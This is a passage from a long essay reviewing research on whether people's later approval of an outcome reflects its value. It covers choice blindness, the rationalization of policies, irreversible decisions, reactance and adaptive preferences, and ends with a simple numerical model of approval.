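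Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, changed the outcome of a choice seconds after people had made it. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked for the reasons for the choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

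Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported only afterwards are included. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps than people with only a few seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. On average, explanations of swapped and real choices scored the same.

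Cushman argues that people can learn something true by inventing reasons for what they did, but that doesn't help much here. A participant who chose the blonde woman and then praises the dark-haired one is explaining a choice she didn't make. If an instinct guided her, it led her to choose the blonde woman.

Choice blindness also occurs when people choose jams and teas in a supermarket, and when they answer questions about morality and politics. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reports that participants in studies of moral and political attitudes immediately noticed a third to a half of altered answers. Wu also found that people comparing AI responses missed 91% of swaps. People seem to notice more changes when they have opinions on the subject, but they still miss many.

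A swap can also affect what people choose later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 40 people, who then chose from every pair again and finally rated each face individually. People chose the same face again 93% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the photograph they chose, but only 57% of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, the originally chosen face scored 1.2 points out of 10 higher than the rejected one without a swap, but only 0.2 points higher after one. The experimenters decided which pairs to swap, so the free-choice artifact can't explain the difference.

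Participants had also spent longer looking at the swapped face, and people tend to like what they have seen more of. In a second experiment, the researchers showed some participants the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These people repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap, a difference that was only just significant. Without a swap or a longer look at the rejected face, people in the two groups had repeated their choices 83% and 88% of the time. Exposure may therefore explain some of the change, but the belief that they had chosen the face probably explains much of it.

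### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. They might not have wanted to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or might not have cared which of two strangers' faces they ended up with. If the card trick was done well, they might also have thought they had pointed to the wrong photograph.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility with 64 people who chose between images on a computer. The researchers swapped 8 of 30 choices and showed the resulting image for five seconds before asking for reasons. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, they explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swaps. Participants had often noticed swaps they had not reported, and their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary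 trials, even when they had said nothing.

This shows that counting complaints overstates choice blindness. Grassi and colleagues consider it conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them, but wider pupils don't prove that someone consciously noticed a swap, and people who learn about a trick may reinterpret a vague feeling that something was odd. The evidence is thinnest for swaps that participants neither reported at the time nor picked out later, for which only 11 people in the first experiment provided data. The longer viewing time and larger number of swaps may also have made detection easier than in the card-trick studies.

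In their 2013 paper, Johansson and colleagues considered whether participants were secretly noticing the swaps and changing their answers to please the experimenter. They argued against this because people who reported a swap changed their later choices much less than people who did not, and because pupils in another of their experiments widened only when people reported the swap. They took the lack of surprise among people who reported no swap as a reason to prefer Bem's self-perception theory to cognitive dissonance, since people who notice nothing unusual have no conflict to resolve. The new pupil measurements contradict the earlier pupil evidence and weaken the argument based on it.

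An approval survey would record the same answer from someone who didn't notice that the face she chose had been swapped and someone who noticed but kept quiet. Making the survey anonymous might get the truth from someone who was only being polite, but it wouldn't change the answer of someone who really believes she chose the other face.

### Judging from an altered record

Suppose the woman who moved compares the two cities by counting their advantages and drawbacks, all of which matter equally to her. The new city had three advantages and the old one had four, and each had two drawbacks, so staying was better by one. If she misremembers one of the old city's advantages, an easy commute, as something that only the new job offered, she counts four advantages for the new city and three for the old one. Moving then looks better by one, even though she counted what she remembers correctly. This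 one error shifts the comparison by two because it adds an advantage to the new city and removes one from the old.

Living in the new city would correct some of these errors. If she spends an hour in traffic every morning, she is unlikely to keep believing the commute is easy. The students in the roommate experiments never had to live with anyone, so they had no such chance to discover their errors. But she learns little from daily life in the new city about what staying in the old one would have been like, so her errors about the option she rejected may last longer.

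Her reasons would not reveal the error, because she would mention the commute as confidently as someone who remembered correctly. Her friend would need a record from before the move, such as a letter in which she weighed the two cities. Henkel and Mather mention a study with such a record, in which women remembered pregnancy and childbirth as more positive than they had described them in their journals at the time.

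## Do people come to approve of what they did not choose and cannot change?

Unlike the woman who chose to move to a new city, an employee whose firm transfers her there has no decision of her own to justify, so if she comes to approve of the transfer, it must be for some other reason. Psychologists have found that people do come to approve of some outcomes they had no say in, such as new laws and election results, and that they often start before the outcome arrives. The memory experiments might suggest otherwise, since people who were assigned an option did not remember it more favorably than the alternative.

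### Warming to an outcome in advance

People tend to prefer the outcomes they expect. Before the 1980 US presidential election, for example, expecting a candidate to win correlated at 0.51 with preferring him. This could be wishful thinking, in which people expect what they already want, or rationalization, in which they come to want what they expect. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) separated the two by giving participants the forecasts.

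In the week before the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey began with a prediction from a supposed group of experts who had called the last four elections correctly. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for Bush. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's victory would be for them.

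Republicans rated each candidate higher when his victory looked more likely. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also rated Bush slightly higher as his victory looked more likely, but this could have been due to chance (p = .07). Independents and undecided voters showed no clear shift. That counts against the idea that people were following the crowd, since voters with no party should have been the easiest to sway.

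In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition over the next three years. Some read about an increase and others about a decrease, and the change was either very large or small. Likelihood affected only the ratings of large changes. Students minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and they were less keen on a large decrease when it was less likely, a reaction known as sour grapes. They may have minded a likely increase less because they took it as a sign that the university needed the money.

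Students still preferred any decrease to any increase, so expecting a bad outcome softened their dislike without reversing it. This kind of effect could help a mildly unwelcome outcome meet the approval criterion, but probably not a hated one. It also means that a survey taken just before an expected event may already include some of the increased acceptance.

### The first days of a new reality

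Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, asked whether approval rises again when an expected outcome takes effect. Her paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, each comparing attitudes just before and just after a known date.

| Event | People surveyed | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling plastic water bottles, San Francisco, 2014 | 79 residents | 29 just before the ban, 50 others the week after | The later group had more positive attitudes to the ban |
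| Ban on smoking in parks and on patios, Ontario, 2015 | 248 smokers, all surveyed once already | 127 two days before the ban, 121 others two days after | The later group lowered their earlier estimates of how much they smoked in those places |
| Donald Trump's inauguration, January 2017 | 621 Americans | The same people in early December, in mid-January and in the three days after | Attitudes to Trump's presidency were more positive afterwards |

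According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, San Franciscans surveyed after the ban thought it less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights than those surveyed before it. But the samples were small, and the two groups were different people, so they may have differed from the start.

The Ontario study measured attitudes indirectly, through smokers' reports of how much of their smoking they had done on patios. A smoker who now remembers doing little of it there has less reason to resent the ban. But smokers might also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal, which would have changed their answers even if their memories and feelings had stayed the same.

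The Trump study is the strongest of the three because Laurin registered the plan in advance and surveyed the same people each time. *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, in Pacific Standard, reports that after the inauguration nearly twice as many participants had become more positive as had become more negative. This ratio doesn't show how much attitudes improved, since it could be the same whether most people had moved by a tenth of a point or by two points.

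A change this fast is hard to explain by experience of the results. A president has done little after three days in office, and nobody has had time to build a life around a new policy the way the woman built one in her new city. Some people might have discovered within a few days of the bans that carrying a bottle or walking to the curb was easier than they had feared. That explanation is less plausible for Trump, since attitudes also improved among people who said they had learned nothing new about him.

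People tended to become more favorable toward Trump after his inauguration, even if they had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Laurin's explanation is that an event feels more real once it is happening, and people who feel stuck with something look for ways to feel better about it. Participants did report that Trump's presidency felt more real after the inauguration, and this seemed to account for their more favorable views.

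The ceremony may have contributed to Laurin's result. In another experiment, described by the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, researchers randomly encouraged some Americans to watch Trump's inaugural address and his first speech to Congress. Those people were afterwards more likely to describe him as presidential. Laurin's finding about viewers who disliked his performance makes this explanation less likely, but someone can dislike a speech and still be impressed by the oath and the crowd.

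Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy begins will overestimate how much opposition it meets afterwards. Three days of data aren't enough to establish how long the improvement lasts. Studies of congestion charges and of Brexit followed opinion for longer.

### Choices that cannot be undone

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the habits of thought that protect people from distress over bad outcomes. People find merits in what they have, blame the source of bad news, or decide that a loss didn't matter much. Gilbert argues that they do this mainly when they can't fix the problem. For example, someone who finds a blind date boring can look for another, so they are less likely than someone with a boring spouse to decide that dull people are kind.

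If this is right, people should be happier with a choice when they can't reverse it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested the idea by teaching Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student printed two photographs that meant something to them, then had to give one away, supposedly to be kept on file in England. The researchers told some students they could swap the prints over the next few days, and the others that their choice was final.

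The students rated how much they preferred one print to the other, once before choosing and again about three days later. Of the 25 who lived with their choice, those whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could still swap did (p = .03). The difference remained about eleven days after the choice, when no one could swap any longer, but was only marginally significant (p = .06).

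Students who knew that their choice would be final might have chosen more carefully. So in a second experiment, the researchers waited until students had chosen before telling them whether the choice was final. Students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 places higher on average than they had before. Students who could exchange theirs did not rank it higher. Only 29 people took part in this comparison, and the result was borderline (p = .05).

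The researchers decided at random whose choices were final, so the free-choice artifact can't explain the difference between the groups. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, and results from groups that small often fail to replicate.

Later work supports the finding and suggests how it might come about. In the three experiments of *Reversible decisions* (2013), people who had made a final choice more readily thought of the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they rejected. People who could still change their choice tended to do the opposite. We therefore can't assume that the lower ratings of reversible choices are the accurate ones, since a student who can still swap her print has a reason to look for its faults, just as one who can't has a reason to overlook them.

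Gilbert and Ebert also credit David Myers with a possible example from outside the laboratory. The average satisfaction of married Americans fell over about 25 years, although easier divorce should have raised it by letting the unhappiest couples leave. Perhaps satisfaction fell because marriage had become a choice that people could reverse, but so much else changed in those years that this explanation is little more than a conjecture.

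Students who only predicted their feelings expected to feel the same whether or not their choice was final. When the researchers described the poster study to other students and asked which version they would rather take part in, most preferred the one that let them change their minds. But the students who couldn't change their minds ended up happier with what they had, so someone who cared only about later approval would have a reason to deny students that option.

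### When people resist instead

People sometimes resent a restriction instead of accepting it, and want the forbidden thing more. Jack Brehm, who also devised the free-choice experiment, named this reaction reactance in 1966. In one of his experiments, people thought much more highly of a record after learning they could not choose it as a gift. More recently, some researchers have worried that vaccination mandates could make people less willing to be vaccinated, as *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* explains.

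In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some students read nothing more. Others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

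Students who thought the law was certain were more favorable to lower limits than those who had read only the expert advice. Students who thought it was merely likely were less favorable than the advice-only group, although that difference was only marginally significant (p = .06). Neither effect appeared among students who rarely drove, presumably because the law would affect them little.

But the students could have reasonably inferred that a law certain to pass was a good one, since it may have met no opposition. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 258 Americans, about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a plan for the United States and half about the same plan for India. If certainty affected people's views only as a clue to the law's quality, it should have affected their views of the Indian ban too.

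It had no clear effect. But Americans who read that a ban was certain in their own country said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still vote the ban down said it mattered more to them, even when the chance of that was "quite small". In this experiment, people responded to a likely ban much as they did to a somewhat less likely one, and only certainty reversed their response.

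That seems to conflict with the tuition study, in which students already minded a large increase less when it was 80% likely than when it was 20% likely. The results may be compatible, because Kay and colleagues had no group that rated tuition changes without a forecast. Their students could have resented every possible increase, but resented the likely ones somewhat less. Or tuition may be different because an increase costs students money but doesn't forbid anything.

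Another, less psychological explanation for the difference between certain and uncertain laws is that some people may treat a survey as a chance to complain. They may complain about a law that officials have yet to vote on because this might help to stop it, then stop complaining once the law is settled. Their stated approval would then rise without their liking the law any better.

In the largest recent study, *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) argue that much of the resistance to policies such as carbon taxes, car bans and vaccination mandates is temporary. They used survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with another 4,629, according to a University of Innsbruck seminar abstract, *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*. People reacted more negatively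 to policies before they took effect than after. Beforehand, they focused more on what they would personally lose than on what society would gain, and pointing out the gains reduced their resistance.

This complicates the use of before-and-after surveys to measure the acceptance boost, because the same rise in approval can reflect different boosts. Suppose a carbon tax is worth −1 to a driver, who rates it −2 the month before it starts because she is thinking only about the cost of fuel. A month later she rates it −1. Her approval has risen by one point, but the boost is zero, because the later rating is accurate. Suppose another driver, for whom the tax is worth −2, has been getting used to the idea for months. She rates it −1 beforehand and 0 afterwards. Her approval has also risen by one point, but the boost is 2, half of which came before the first survey.

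### A motive to defend the way things are

Laurin interprets her field studies through system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. Its central claim, as Jost puts it in ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, is that people are motivated, often without realizing it, to defend and justify the social, economic and political arrangements they live under. Dissonance researchers had mostly studied people justifying their own actions. System justification theorists extend the idea to arrangements people had no part in making, including some that harm them. Believing these arrangements are fair makes life feel less uncertain and threatening, so people become more satisfied with them.

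The most troubling prediction for the approval criterion is that disadvantaged people may sometimes defend a system more strongly than privileged people do, because they have more to explain away. If so, the people a policy hurts most could be among those who approve of it. Mark Brandt tested this prediction in 2013 with survey data from about 150,000 people in the United States and many other countries. He mostly found either no meaningful difference between the groups or that privileged people saw the system as more legitimate.

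Other critics, including Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears, accept that disadvantaged people sometimes support the system but doubt that a special motive is needed to explain it. Disadvantaged people may expect their group to rise within the system, or they may be proud of their country and reluctant to think badly of it.

The photograph experiment gives another reason for doubt. Students seem to have become fonder of a print of their college friends when they were stuck with it, although the print had nothing to do with a political system. A general tendency to make the best of what one can't change would explain both that result and the reaction to Trump's inauguration, without any wish to see society as fair.

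Much of the experimental evidence described here also comes from a few overlapping teams. Kay worked on both the tuition study and the speed-limit study, and Laurin worked on both the speed-limit study and the field studies. The work by Granulo and colleagues is useful partly because it comes from a different group and uses far larger samples. It supports the claim that opposition falls once a policy is in place, but it offers little evidence on whether people are defending the system, since Granulo and colleagues attribute the change to what people pay attention to.

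### Where the acceptance boost is largest

For someone running an approval survey, the circumstances in which approval rises matter more than the dispute over motives. Approval rises when an outcome is certain, at least for restrictions on what people may do. It also seems to rise when the outcome is permanent, judging by the studies of photographs and posters. Laurin's earlier research also found that people rationalize situations they can't physically leave. People's beliefs about whether an outcome is certain, permanent or escapable probably matter more than the facts, so people may still resist a permanent law if they expect the next government to repeal it.

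The outcome also has to matter to the person. Frequent drivers, committed partisans and students facing a large change in tuition all adjusted their views, while people with little at stake did not. But there must be some limit to what people will rationalize. Laurin and colleagues suggest that people would not rationalize a sudden announcement that the state would arrange all marriages, however certain it was. Laurin also notes that many people intensely dislike the status quo, and that opinion doesn't always follow the law to the same degree. Americans' support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but the Supreme Court's decision to legalize same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift.

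People also find it harder to rationalize when they can notice themselves doing it, according to UBC Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a summary of research by Laurin's group. An employee who has just read about these experiments might be more suspicious of her growing fondness for the town her firm sent her to.

Suppose the firm transfers two employees to that town, one for a six-month trial and the other permanently. The first keeps comparing the town with home, because she will soon have to say whether she wants to stay. The second has sold her house and has no other job to go to, so she starts looking for things to like. If the firm surveys them both after three months, the second may well give the better rating, even if the town suits them equally badly. A manager who judged transfers by such surveys would conclude that permanent ones work better and would stop offering trials. Employees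 would then lose the easiest way to get out of a mistaken transfer.

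## When do adapted wants misstate what is good for a person?

In a fable that Aesop and La Fontaine both tell, a fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the fable, first in a 1982 essay and then in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, a want that has shifted, usually downward, to fit what is available. The employee who stops wanting to go home after a permanent transfer may also have an adaptive preference.

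Elster argued that the fox's lack of interest in the grapes can't justify keeping them from him, since he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, fencing off the vine costs the fox nothing. The approval criterion has the same problem because it relies on what people want after the event. But an adapted want isn't always a mistake. A runner with a ruined knee may come to love swimming, and few people would say she is fooling herself.

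### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster thought people who want things they can't have may escape the frustration in two ways. In adaptive preference formation, a process such as reducing cognitive dissonance changes their wants "behind their backs". In character planning, they understand why they are frustrated and deliberately try to want something else, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended.

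His example is a man who misses a promotion. If the man says his superiors fear his ability, he is misjudging the situation. If he decides the top job isn't worth having, he may have an adaptive preference. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the free time the lesser job leaves him, he is engaging in character planning.

Elster also expected the results to differ. Adaptation usually works by downgrading what is out of reach, while character planning aims to upgrade what is within reach. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people want less than they could get. Suppose the man values the top job at 8 and his own at 5. If his opinion of the top job falls to 4, he will be glad he wasn't promoted, but his own job will still be worth only 5 to him. If he learns to use his evenings so well that his own job becomes worth 9 to him, he will also be glad, and he will be better off by 4. Asking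 whether he is glad he wasn't promoted would not distinguish the two cases.

### Tests for telling them apart

One of Elster's tests for adapted wants is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If she wants to stay in a town and knows she could leave, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants to stay. A weaker sign that a want isn't adapted is that the person still wants many things she can't have. She probably doesn't adjust her wants to fit her circumstances, so her liking for the one thing she is stuck with is more credible.

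Elster also tentatively suggested that a change in what is available should not reverse a person's ranking of any two options. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch them when he gives up on grapes. A character planner might stop distinguishing between things he can no longer have, but he wouldn't reverse their order. Elster's example of a reversal is a farm laborer who moves to the city and now prefers the mechanized kind of farming that he used to rank last.

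A ranking can also reverse because someone has learned something. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that a laborer who is reluctant to leave the countryside may lose that reluctance once he has moved. Elster asked whether such a man would have discovered the merits of city life or resigned himself to it. After moving back, he should still prefer the city if he had discovered its merits, but his old preference should return if he had only adapted. Elster didn't consider this test decisive, because an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that produced it, and people can lose a preference they gained by learning.

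Researchers could run this test by surveying people who return home from the city. But those who choose to return are likely to be those who liked the city least, so a fair test would need people who returned for some other reason, such as a factory closing.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposed testing instead whether a person's preferences are still consistent with one another. A fox who loves sweet fruit but despises these sweet grapes has changed his ranking without changing the reasons behind it. A character planner would instead try to change his taste for sweet fruit in general. An interviewer could check for the fox's inconsistency by asking the man who missed the promotion whether he would want the top job for his daughter.

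David Zimmerman objected that this test misses some kinds of adaptation. For example, a fox who unconsciously came to dislike all sweet fruit would have coherent preferences that it had not planned. People may also make their preferences seem coherent by changing what their reasons mean, an error that *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies in some cases. The man might insist that he still cares about success, but now use "success" to mean getting home by five.

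In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never found a principled line between the two processes. Both have causes, so having a cause can't distinguish them. Adaptation can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without anyone planning them. Asking whether a person approves of her own wants doesn't help either, because that approval may itself be an adaptation. Colburn borrows the example of a wife who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants.

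He proposes that adaptation undermines autonomy when its influence is covert, meaning that it could not explain the want if the person knew about it. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realizes he thinks so only because they are out of reach. The runner can know that she took up swimming because of her knee and still enjoy it just as much.

This suggests explaining the mechanism to people and asking again whether they approve. If they stop approving, their approval probably depended on not knowing. If they still approve, the result is harder to interpret, because they may simply have found new reasons, as people did for faces they had never chosen. Colburn's test is also about whether a want is really the person's own, not whether satisfying it would be good for her, and a want with a suspicious origin may still be for something worthwhile.

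### Contentment among deprived people

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pay more attention to the life a person leads than to how her wants arose. Sen argued that people who have long been poor or subordinate often learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for more. Anyone who judged their welfare by their satisfaction would therefore underestimate what they lack.

One of Sen's examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen proposed judging welfare by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can avoid preventable illness. Nussbaum drew up a list of these capabilities.

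She also describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government program reached them, they didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they began to demand clean water and a visiting health worker. They were also much more discontented, so an approval survey would have made the program look like a failure.

Elster discusses a similar result from *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War. Soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Frequent promotion may have given them unrealistic hopes. Elster adds that soldiers may have stopped suppressing their ambitions once they had a real chance of promotion.

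Elster applies the idea to a simplified version of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers rate their lives at 6 out of 10 and don't want factories. Industry arrives anyway and their tastes change. They now rate their lives at 5. They would rate a return to the village at 2 and a richer industrial society at 8. They approve of the change, yet they are less satisfied than before. If the ratings are comparable, someone who wanted to maximize satisfaction would have kept the factories out. Elster thinks this could be the wrong decision, because people who have stopped fitting their wants to a narrow life have gained autonomy, which can be worth some frustration. He admits that his argument has a gap, since some of the frustration might come from false expectations.

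The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that critics have condemned too many adaptive preferences. Our past choices generally influence our wants, and we don't usually regard those wants as irrational for that reason. He argues that we should presume adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing unless the person would not endorse them on reflection.

It is unclear how much reflection this requires. If a moment's thought is enough, people may endorse preferences that contradict each other. If they need full information about every alternative, hardly anyone could pass. Reflection may also do little for one of Sen's widows. If she has never expected to be healthy, she may think carefully about her health and still find nothing to complain about.

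Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, warns that outsiders can misread what deprived people say and do. A woman who lets her husband and sons eat first may want the food as much as they do, but think that a quarrel would do her more harm than good. If so, she is making the best of bad options and her wants haven't adapted, so an aid worker who tried to correct them would be addressing the wrong problem.

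Khader still thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, developed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. But she treats that suspicion as a reason to talk with the person about what they value, not as permission to overrule them.

### What disabled people report about their lives

Disability is a harder case than malnutrition because people disagree about how much a disabled person has lost. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of respondents with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life good or excellent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate.

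In most of the studies covered by Avram Hiller's 2023 review, which the encyclopedia describes, disabled people rated their well-being somewhat lower than other people did, and for certain disabilities the ratings were much lower. The review does not support some scholars' conclusion that the two groups' ratings are about equal. Hiller argues that prejudice and discrimination probably don't explain the whole difference. But he also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives.

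Skeptics say that even these ratings are too high, because disabled people have lowered their expectations. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes argues that the skeptics assume what they need to prove. Everyone adapts to their circumstances to some extent. We can dismiss a disabled person's contentment as adaptation, while accepting other people's, only if we already believe that disability is bad for her. Without that assumption, the same argument would let us dismiss the contentment of women who are glad to be women in a society that favors men.

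Barnes defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference". She means that it may be good, bad or indifferent for a person, depending on what it is combined with, and that it would not generally make people worse off in a society without prejudice against them. In a reply to two critics, Barnes (2016) argues that they overlooked the special problems of knowledge raised by discussing a marginalized group such as disabled people. Non-disabled people's intuitions about disabled lives may reflect the same prejudice that makes those lives harder.

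Her argument is a good reason not to discount these reports merely because people have adapted, but it doesn't establish that every report is accurate. Some reports cover more than the speaker has experienced. A woman who was born deaf knows how good her life is far better than a hearing stranger does, but not from experience what it would have been like with hearing. Someone who became deaf at thirty has at least lived both with and without hearing.

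Outside standards can be wrong too. Nussbaum's early list of capabilities included the use of all five senses, which implied that a blind or deaf person could not flourish. Since about 2000 she has used broader wording because she recognized that many disabled people live well.

In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) considers the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being. He argues that neither supports a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their own lives.

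Begon distinguishes whether a preference is irrational from whether it is a poor guide to what society owes the person. For example, a wheelchair user might lose interest in a library because it has no ramp. Her preference may be rational, and she may have a full life without the library, but the town may still owe her a ramp. An approval survey would not reveal this obligation even if she answered accurately.

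### When each option is preferred once it is in place

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the term "adaptive preferences" more broadly than Elster does. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares judging an economy by preferences that the economy has shaped to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks we can still judge by these preferences if we know how they change.

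His condition applies to any two options, x and y. If a person prefers x when her tastes have adapted to y, she must still prefer x once her tastes have adapted to x. Preferences that meet this condition are adaptive. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after settling there. A person who always wants to be in the other city violates the condition. Someone whose tastes never change satisfies it, so calling a preference adaptive in this sense is not a criticism.

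The condition also allows a person to prefer whichever option she has. Suppose a laborer could live in a village or a city and would rate them as follows.

| | Village | City |
|---|---|---|
| After adapting to the village | 7 | 5 |
| After adapting to the city | 4 | 6 |

He prefers whichever place he is living in, the village or the city, so nothing violates the condition. Whoever decides where he lives can count on his later approval, as with Sunstein's Mary and her two health plans.

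If the numbers record only what he would choose, we could double everything in the second row, to 8 and 12, without changing any of his choices. The city would then appear better, with 12 against the village's 7, so the original 7 and 6 don't show that the village is better. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, holds that such numbers are not comparable when they come from different tastes. Someone who disagrees needs a separate argument that a 7 from the villager means more satisfaction than a 6 from the city dweller.

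Von Weizsäcker's own solution is to look for a series of smaller steps. Suppose there is also a market town. While the man lives in the village, he would rather move to the town than stay, but he wouldn't want to live in the city. Once he is used to the town, he prefers the city to both. Once he is used to the city, he doesn't want to leave. He can therefore get from the village to the city by moves he favors in advance, but he can't get back that way. Von Weizsäcker would count this as a reason to rank the city higher than the village.

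This method can fail when there are only a few options. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options: a person used to A prefers B, a person used to B prefers C, and a person used to C prefers A. After each move, she can still prefer her new option to the one she left, so the condition holds, but three moves bring her back to where she started. He proves that such cycles are impossible under further assumptions, including that people always want more of every good and that their preferences vary smoothly as quantities change. These assumptions may suit baskets of groceries, but not a choice between two jobs or two cities.

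People who crave whatever they lack can end up with less of everything, rather than just going in circles. Elster retells an early example from von Weizsäcker, in which a man with this taste has half a loaf of bread and one and a half bottles of wine. He is short of bread, so he accepts three-quarters of a loaf and half a bottle instead. Now he wants wine, so he accepts a quarter of a loaf and three-quarters of a bottle. He welcomed both changes, but he now has half as much of everything as he had at the start. Elster adds that a very conservative person, who values most what he already has most of, would refuse the same changes in reverse, even though they would double what he has.

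Von Weizsäcker sees a practical benefit in the way tastes adapt. In a market economy, entrepreneurs can introduce products that most people would have voted against, and people may later agree that the change was an improvement. But as in the two-option case, they might have been equally pleased without it.

### Improvement and hidden loss

The runner who now loves swimming and the widow who doesn't complain of her illness may both say they are content. The runner has gained a sport she can do and enjoy, but the widow is still ill. A doctor could discover her illness without asking whether she minds it, so there is evidence of her loss that doesn't depend on her approval.

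When no such evidence exists, as in a choice between two cities, it may help to ask what the person misses. The runner can say that she misses running and still be happy with her life, whereas the fox would lose his reason for not wanting the grapes if he admitted they were sweet. Contentment is therefore more credible when a person can be honest about what they gave up and still be content. It would be more credible still if they could have the old option back and turned it down.

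A person may have adapted well to a loss even if they would reverse it. The runner would probably accept a new knee, but that would show only that she preferred to run again. She could still have enjoyed her years of swimming and had a good life without running.

Asking people what they miss works less well when they have never had the thing they lack. The women in Andhra Pradesh could not have missed clean water the way the runner misses running. They came to see its absence as a problem only because of a government program, and this made them less content.

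## How much of later approval tracks the value of the outcome?

The women in Andhra Pradesh became less content as their prospects improved, and the fox was content without any grapes. These cases show that people's approval of an outcome can fail to match its value, but not how often or by how much. To find out, researchers need to compare people who were alike beforehand but got different outcomes. They have done this at abortion clinics with time limits, on a coin-tossing website, in a draft lottery and in a trial that included fake knee surgery.

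### A model with numbers

The earlier sum of value and acceptance boost left out noise, which covers passing influences on a rating, such as the person's mood or a misread question. Adding it gives

approval = value + acceptance boost + noise

Suppose the pass mark is 5, outcome A is worth 6, and outcome B is worth 4. B should fail, but whether it does depends on the boosts, ignoring noise.

| Acceptance boost | Approval of A | Approval of B | Result |
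|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Only A passes |
| 3 for each | 9 | 7 | Both pass, and A is ahead |
| 3 for A, 6 for B | 9 | 10 | Both pass, and B is ahead |

The last row could arise if B is irreversible and A is not, since people seem to come to like an outcome more when they can't reverse it.

A larger survey reduces the noise but not the boost. If random errors have a standard deviation of 2, they will typically shift the average of 100 answers by only 0.2. But the boost pushes every answer in the same direction, so even a survey of a million people would give B an average score very close to 10, with the boost included.

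The less the boosts from rationalization vary between outcomes, the more closely differences in approval track differences in value. If every outcome got the same boost, an outcome that scored 2 points higher than another would be 2 points better. If values and boosts instead varied independently, following bell curves of equal width, it would be only 1 point better on average.

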